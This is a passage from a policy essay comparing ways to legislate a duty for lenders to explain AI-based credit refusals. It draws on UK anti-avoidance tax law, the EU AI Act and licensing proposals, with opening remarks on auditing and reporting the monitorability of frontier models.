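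Outside audits could close part of this gap if auditors can examine a model's internals. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can look for hidden behaviour using whatever methods exist at the time, rather than repeat the evaluation by sending prompts and reading answers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one House measure would require outside audits, but the measure had not reached a full House vote by mid-September. Under a voluntary accord, the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Deeper access has some precedent, since several developers shared internal models and their raw reasoning with the evaluation group METR for a risk assessment in early 2026.

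Europe comes closest to a legal duty to report on reasoning. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has developers report monitorability to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that every developer should report, including how legible and faithful its models' reasoning is and how much a monitor gains from reading it. The three leading developers each report some of these measures, but none reports all five. Reporting alone may change little, since OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway.

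Governments can also use funding and procurement to encourage the understanding that they cannot yet require. The FAS memo recommends grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability research, and agreements under which federal agencies and AI companies look for vulnerabilities together. It also recommends that agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, counting a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. This would reverse the usual incentive by rewarding developers for showing that their models can be explained, rather than for claiming that they can't. Developers might then exaggerate how explainable their models are, and according to the memo, nobody yet has a good way to rank how interpretable different systems are.

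## Ways of drafting the duty, compared

A legislature can make banks explain their refusals without banning credit models, whereas a duty to explain frontier models would amount to a ban. The wording therefore matters more in lending, and the original clause, "a lender shall explain any refusal made with an AI system", could be much improved. The redrafts below differ in which lenders escape the duty, which lenders they burden needlessly and how much work they leave for a regulator. The costs are invented, as before.

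### A flat duty, with unexplained refusals void

> A lender that refuses an application shall give the applicant the specific reasons that determined the refusal. An unaccepted counteroffer, or silence for 30 days, counts as a refusal. A refusal without reasons is void.

This draft does not use the term "AI system", so the bank gains nothing by arguing that its software isn't one or by paying an officer to click "confirm". The second sentence covers the offer at 60% interest and stops the bank from leaving an application undecided forever.

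The legislature still has to decide what "void" means. If the application becomes open again, the bank can refuse it a second time with a letter and loses very little. If the applicant automatically gets the loan, each missing letter could be expensive. On a €10,000 loan with a 14% chance of losing the whole sum, the bank expects to lose €1,400 before interest. That would make banks careful, but it would also give loans to people who are likely to default. It would be safer to require a fresh decision within a week and a fixed payment of €200 to the applicant. A bank that sent no letters to 100,000 people would then owe €20 million.

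A duty to send applicants a letter with reasons is easy to enforce because an applicant knows whether she got the letter. But she can't tell whether the reasons are true, so a dishonest bank can keep using an opaque model by inventing reasons, while an honest bank has to give the model up. The duty would also require banks to give reasons to identity thieves.

### A "reasonable" explanation

> A lender that refuses an application shall give the applicant a reasonable explanation.

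The word "reasonable" lets a bank keep its fraud checks secret from identity thieves, and lets a credit union write a shorter letter than a national bank. But at first nobody knows what the word requires, so a bank that wants to do as little as possible can send boilerplate and wait for somebody to sue. The courts may then settle on a low standard, as American courts did with "undue hardship".

Vague wording can also make honest firms do too much. Suppose short letters would cost the bank €50,000 a year and full ones €300,000. Its lawyers think a court would probably accept the short letters, but they see a 20% chance of a €2 million fine, which brings the expected cost of the short letters to €450,000. The bank therefore pays for the full ones or abandons a useful model. With a fine of €500,000, the expected cost would be only €150,000 and the bank would send the short letters. The size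 of the penalty matters as much as the vagueness. The law could require the regulator to order a better letter before fining anyone, but a cynical bank could then send inadequate letters without risking a fine until it received an order. It would be better to reserve this leniency for banks that recorded at the time why they thought their letters were adequate.

The other common complaint is that vague duties undermine *legal certainty*, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them. Herbosch argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that sweeping ethical mandates like the AI Act and the American proposal to suspend state AI laws both reduce certainty for everyone. He prefers narrow procedural duties, such as good documentation and clear accountability, built into existing areas of law. An inspector can easily check whether a document exists, but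 the document doesn't help an applicant if nobody reads it. Documentation is more useful as support for another duty, because a court can judge the bank's letter against it.

The legislature can also define the vague word by its purpose, for example by writing the *Dun & Bradstreet* test into the statute. Courts would still have to apply the definition, but boilerplate would clearly fail it.

Some people want much more precise definitions for the most dangerous systems. Their argument comes from the debate over banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Campaigners often define AGI as any AI that could cause human extinction. Nobody can prove that a system meets this definition until the harm has happened, and until then every company can argue that its system is safe. Arms control instead relies on things that can be measured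 before any harm occurs. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and missile export controls are strictest for rockets that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Ordinary law can tolerate vague definitions because society survives a wrong verdict, but society might not survive if companies mostly evaded a ban on AGI.

That last premise doesn't hold for lending. If a court wrongly accepts a poor letter, one applicant goes without an explanation, and a later judgment can correct the standard. In lending, only countable matters such as the 30-day limit need a precise rule. The argument is stronger for frontier models, but a precise rule helps only if it follows the danger closely. The American ban on assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 listed particular models and features and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. A limit on the computing power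 used in training could similarly miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

### Feasible with the best available alternative

> A lender shall give the fullest accurate explanation that any suitable and available system would allow, unless it proves that using such a system would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent.

This duty depends on what the bank could use, as technology-forcing limits do in American safety law, so the bank cannot use its own model's opacity as an excuse. The bank also bears the burden of proof, as British employers do under section 40. Given the earlier figures, it would have to switch models.

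The bank could still rig the comparison, so the objection that regulators lack expertise is most serious here. Because the bank bears the burden of proof, the regulator only has to find fault with its comparison, but spotting a rigged comparison usually takes the skill to build an honest one. If 300 lenders each filed a comparison that took a specialist five days to check, the regulator would need about seven specialists for a year. Checking a random tenth would take one specialist less than a year, and might be enough if the penalty for rigging were high.

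The draft is hardest on small lenders, because a comparison costs them about as much as it costs a national bank. The statute should let a supplier make one comparison for all the small lenders that use its model.

### Approval before use

> No lender may use a system to assess applicants until the lender has proved to the regulator that it can accurately explain each refusal and the regulator has approved the system.

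In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue for licensing, under which an activity is unlawful until the firm proves that it should be allowed. Their reasons are that lawsuits take years while the harm spreads, that developers often have far more resources than the authorities supervising them, and that firms treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Acting late can also hurt users. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and many users were distressed at losing them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have spared it from choosing between letting harm continue and distressing users.

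Their proposal would make a developer justify a system's use by showing that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. It would not require explanation, so an opaque credit model could pass if its developer proved that it was accurate and fair and that errors could be corrected. A legislature that wants applicants to get reasons has to make them a separate condition, as the sample clause does.

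The AI Act also requires a check before sale, but the provider of a credit model carries it out itself. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, blames lobbying by technology companies and member states for the Act's reliance on self-certification and its weak oversight. She recommends third-party assessments and external audits. Malgieri and Pasquale, writing before the Act was final, objected that providers would not have to publish their justification. They want the regulator to publish at least a summary of it, and to use the justification when reconsidering the risks.

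A licence covers the system but not each letter the bank sends afterwards. A bank could win approval with careful explanations and then let them deteriorate, or its officers could paste applications into an unapproved chatbot. Licensing also makes retraining difficult for honest banks. If approval takes six months and the bank needs to retrain its model every three, the approved version will always be out of date. If using an outdated model raised losses from 8.0% to 8.2% of the €100 million the bank lends, the delay would cost it €200,000 a year. The regulator could reduce this cost by approving some changes in advance, such as new weights calculated from recent loans with the same inputs.

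Licensing is also the draft most likely to entrench incumbents. An application that costs €200,000 to prepare adds €2 to each of the bank's refusals in the first year and €1,000 to each of the credit union's. An established lender can keep using its old model while it waits for approval, but a new lender has no income. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and suggest that a firm might have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than a million people. That would protect newcomers, but a million people would be affected before the check, which gives up much of the advantage of prior approval.

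They also point out that licence fees could pay for the expertise regulators lack. A €50,000 fee for each of 60 credit models would raise €3 million, enough to cover 30 specialists at €100,000 a year. Charging the supplier once for each model would be much cheaper for credit unions than charging every lender.

### A general rule against avoidance

Banks will look for arrangements just outside the duty, however carefully a legislature drafts it. British governments used to outlaw tax avoidance schemes one at a time. *Tax avoidance*, a history of the policy from 1997 to 2010, describes an "arms race" in which each new law led to new schemes, which led to more laws. In 2011 a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended a narrow general rule against abusive schemes, and Parliament enacted one in the *Finance Act 2013*.

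To use the rule, the tax authority HMRC must show that it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Many innocent choices, including some pension contributions, would meet that test. HMRC must also show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The court considers all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the policy behind the tax law, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. HMRC's earlier acceptance of the practice may count in the taxpayer's favour.

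Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness test*. A judge who thinks a scheme was unreasonable must still ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree. If so, the taxpayer wins. The rule is therefore less of a threat to honest taxpayers than an ordinary test of reasonableness. When it applies, HMRC can make "just and reasonable" adjustments to cancel the tax advantage, and since 2016 the taxpayer has also faced a penalty of 60% of the advantage's value.

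An explainability statute could copy the test:

> This duty applies as if an arrangement had not been made if avoiding the duty was one of its main purposes and entering into it cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, given the purposes of this Act.

If the duty covered only "solely automated" refusals, this clause would catch a bank that paid an officer to click "confirm", or one that split an application into eleven to use an exemption for small loans. A bank that hired competent reviewers for €600,000 a year might have the same motive, but its applicants would get a real human decision, and somebody could reasonably defend that arrangement. The clause would not catch a bank that chose an opaque model because it predicts better. The legislature must also state the purposes of the duty, or courts will have to guess which results fit those purposes.

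The penalty has to be higher than in tax law. Suppose the officer's clicks cost the bank €60,000 and save it €300,000 in explanations. If the bank loses in court, it has to write the explanations after all and pay the tax-law penalty of 60% of what it avoided, or €180,000. The bank still expects to save money as long as its chance of losing is below 50%. An explanation that arrives two years late, unlike late tax, is also nearly worthless to an applicant who has long since borrowed elsewhere.

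Before HMRC cancels a tax advantage, it normally has to ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion, which a court must consider but need not follow. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counts 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying people. A minister told Parliament in 2019 that every opinion so far had favoured HMRC, but this may only show that HMRC picked easy cases, since it chooses which ones to refer. HMRC had used the panel's opinions to issue over 3,700 notices, because one opinion can cover everyone who bought the same scheme. Letting one opinion cover many users would also be useful against suppliers that sold the same workaround to many banks.

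The rule has not ended the cycle of new avoidance schemes and new laws against them. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns another arrangement for disguising pay, 13 years after the rule took effect, and the panel again found that using it was not a reasonable course of action. Parliament has also kept legislating against particular practices. Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026) records a debate on clauses that would ban the promotion of avoidance schemes with no realistic prospect of success. The rule may still have deterred many other schemes, but there is no record of the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

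The panel hasn't made the rule much more predictable either. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions one opinion on when an arrangement may not be abusive, but *Tax Adviser* complains that the many similar cases teach advisers little about where the limits are.

India's version of the rule shows what can go wrong without the British safeguards. In its newsletter *Tax Scout* (2026), the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas complains that taxpayers have to prove the commercial substance of their transactions, and that officials have invoked the rule against company restructurings that a tribunal had already approved. The firm advises taxpayers and so has an interest in complaining, but drafters do have to choose who bears the burden of proof. A bank should have to prove an excuse that depends on its own costs and systems, but a regulator that accuses the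 bank of abuse should have to prove the abuse, as HMRC does.

The British safeguards have weakened too. Since 2020 HMRC has been able to issue a protective notice before the panel has considered a case. If the taxpayer doesn't appeal, the notice can take effect without the panel's opinion, but the 60% penalty then doesn't apply.

### A short duty with the details elsewhere

> A lender shall give each refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, with the content that the regulator prescribes.

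Legislators rarely know enough about credit models to write detailed rules, and a regulator can revise those rules without a new statute. Under the AI Act, European standards bodies write most of the details. If a high-risk system conforms to a *harmonised standard* that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The provider doesn't have to prove separately that the system is "sufficiently transparent", and an authority that disagrees has to rebut the presumption.

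This *presumption of conformity* gives honest firms the certainty that vague duties lack, but it can also protect a provider that meets a weak standard. If a standard required only a description of a model's explanatory features, a provider could comply even if its model had hardly any. The presumption also doesn't help with the bank's letter to the applicant, because it covers the provider's duties and can't settle what Article 86 means by "the main elements of the decision".

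The larger problem has been delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The only standard they had published by October 2026 deals with quality management in firms that provide AI systems, not with explanations. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give providers the presumption.

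A firm that would rather not comply has little reason to hurry its experts on a standards committee. Legislators can change this by writing a strict default into the statute. For example, until the regulator prescribes what the letters must contain, each one might have to list every factor that lowered the applicant's score and by how much. Applicants would get long letters for a while, and banks would have a strong interest in helping the regulator finish.

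AI adds another argument for leaving details to a regulator. The SocioHack experiment suggested that searching a fixed text for loopholes is becoming easier, and a bank's lawyers can keep searching after the drafters have finished. That favours faster amendment and broad standards, which contain fewer precise terms to exploit. American export-control officials, for example, already issue some rules before collecting comments on them.

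Both remedies have limits. A broad standard works only if somebody judges each scheme individually. If AI helped 300 lenders devise 300 different schemes, one judge spending two weeks on each would need more than eleven years. Frequent amendment mainly burdens honest lenders. A lender that had to rewrite its letters four times a year, at €20,000 a time, would pay €80,000 a year and often be a version behind. One compromise is to let the regulator add quickly to a list of forbidden arrangements, which honest lenders could mostly ignore, but change the required content of letters only every two years.

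### Exemptions that firms must register and renew

> A lender may rely on an exemption only after entering it, with reasons, in a public register. The entry lapses after two years unless the lender renews it on fresh evidence.

A register lets applicants, journalists and competitors see who is using an exemption and why. The AI Act's register for Article 6(3) shows who is using one, but the public entry no longer includes the provider's reasons. Expiry also means that the bank has to justify keeping its exemption, whereas usually people who object have to persuade somebody to remove it. Expiry suits excuses based on the state of technology, because they soon go out of date.

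The obvious way to avoid the duty is to claim that it never applied, so no exemption is needed. New York employers could do this by staying silent. To prevent it, the law could require every large lender to file a one-line declaration each year that it is covered, exempt or not using scoring software. A missing declaration would be easy to detect, and an inspector could disprove a false one by looking at the lender's computers.

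If 300 lenders each registered two exemptions, renewed every two years, and an official spent two hours on each renewal, the work would average 600 hours a year, less than half of one person's time. But a two-hour check can easily become a formality, so the regulator would have to examine some entries thoroughly. Small lenders might lose an exemption they deserve because they forgot to renew it, so theirs should apply automatically if their whole company group is below a fixed size. Fraud exemptions need only a general public description, with the details going to the regulator.

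A legislature can instead make the exemption expire for everyone unless legislators vote to renew it. This forces a review, but few refused applicants will turn up to counter the banking lobby, which will be there for every vote.

### Combining the drafts

| Draft | Who still escapes | Who is wrongly caught | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat duty, refusals void | banks that give false reasons | honest banks with better but opaque models | low for missing letters, high for false ones |
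| "Reasonable" explanation | banks that send boilerplate until a court objects | cautious banks that do too much | moderate, mostly in court |
| Best available alternative | banks that rig the comparison | small lenders that cannot afford one | high, needs specialists |
| Prior approval | banks whose practice differs from what they submitted | newcomers, and banks that retrain often | high at the start, but fees can pay for it |
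| Anti-avoidance rule | schemes that somebody could reasonably defend | few, if the regulator bears the burden of proof | high per case, low per copy of a scheme |
| Regulator or standards | firms that meet a weak standard, and everyone during delays | firms that need guidance before it exists | moderate and continuous |
| Registered, expiring exemptions | firms that claim the duty never applied | small firms that forget to renew | low, if the checks are routine |

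Several of these drafts work better together. The flat duty can determine when a bank owes a letter, a regulator can prescribe what the letter contains, and an anti-avoidance rule can cover shams that neither the legislature nor the regulator anticipated. A bank's claim that no explainable model would be adequate could go on the register and expire after two years. If a legislature chooses licensing, the bank can compare models as part of its application, before it has spent money on the system and while switching is cheapest.

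Making refusals void is a poor way to enforce a vague duty. If a refusal were void whenever its explanation was not "reasonable", the bank and the applicant might not know for months whether the refusal was valid. Only failures that anyone can see, such as sending no letter, should make a refusal void.

Licensing also works badly if standards arrive late. Under the AI Act, late standards helped postpone the duties while firms kept selling their systems. If a licence depended on a missing standard, the regulator could not approve any new model. Incumbents would gain if their old models could stay in use, so the regulator needs an interim test.

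The Indian complaint suggests that an anti-avoidance rule can undermine the certainty that a licence or a presumption of conformity is meant to give. The statute should specify whether the rule overrides them. For example, the statute could protect a bank for everything it disclosed when it sought approval, but not for anything it concealed.

None of these combinations lets an applicant detect false reasons in a letter that is specific and arrives on time. The regulator needs the power to sample letters at random and test the stated reasons against the model. If 5% of a bank's letters cited a factor that played no part in the decision, a random check of 60 letters would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
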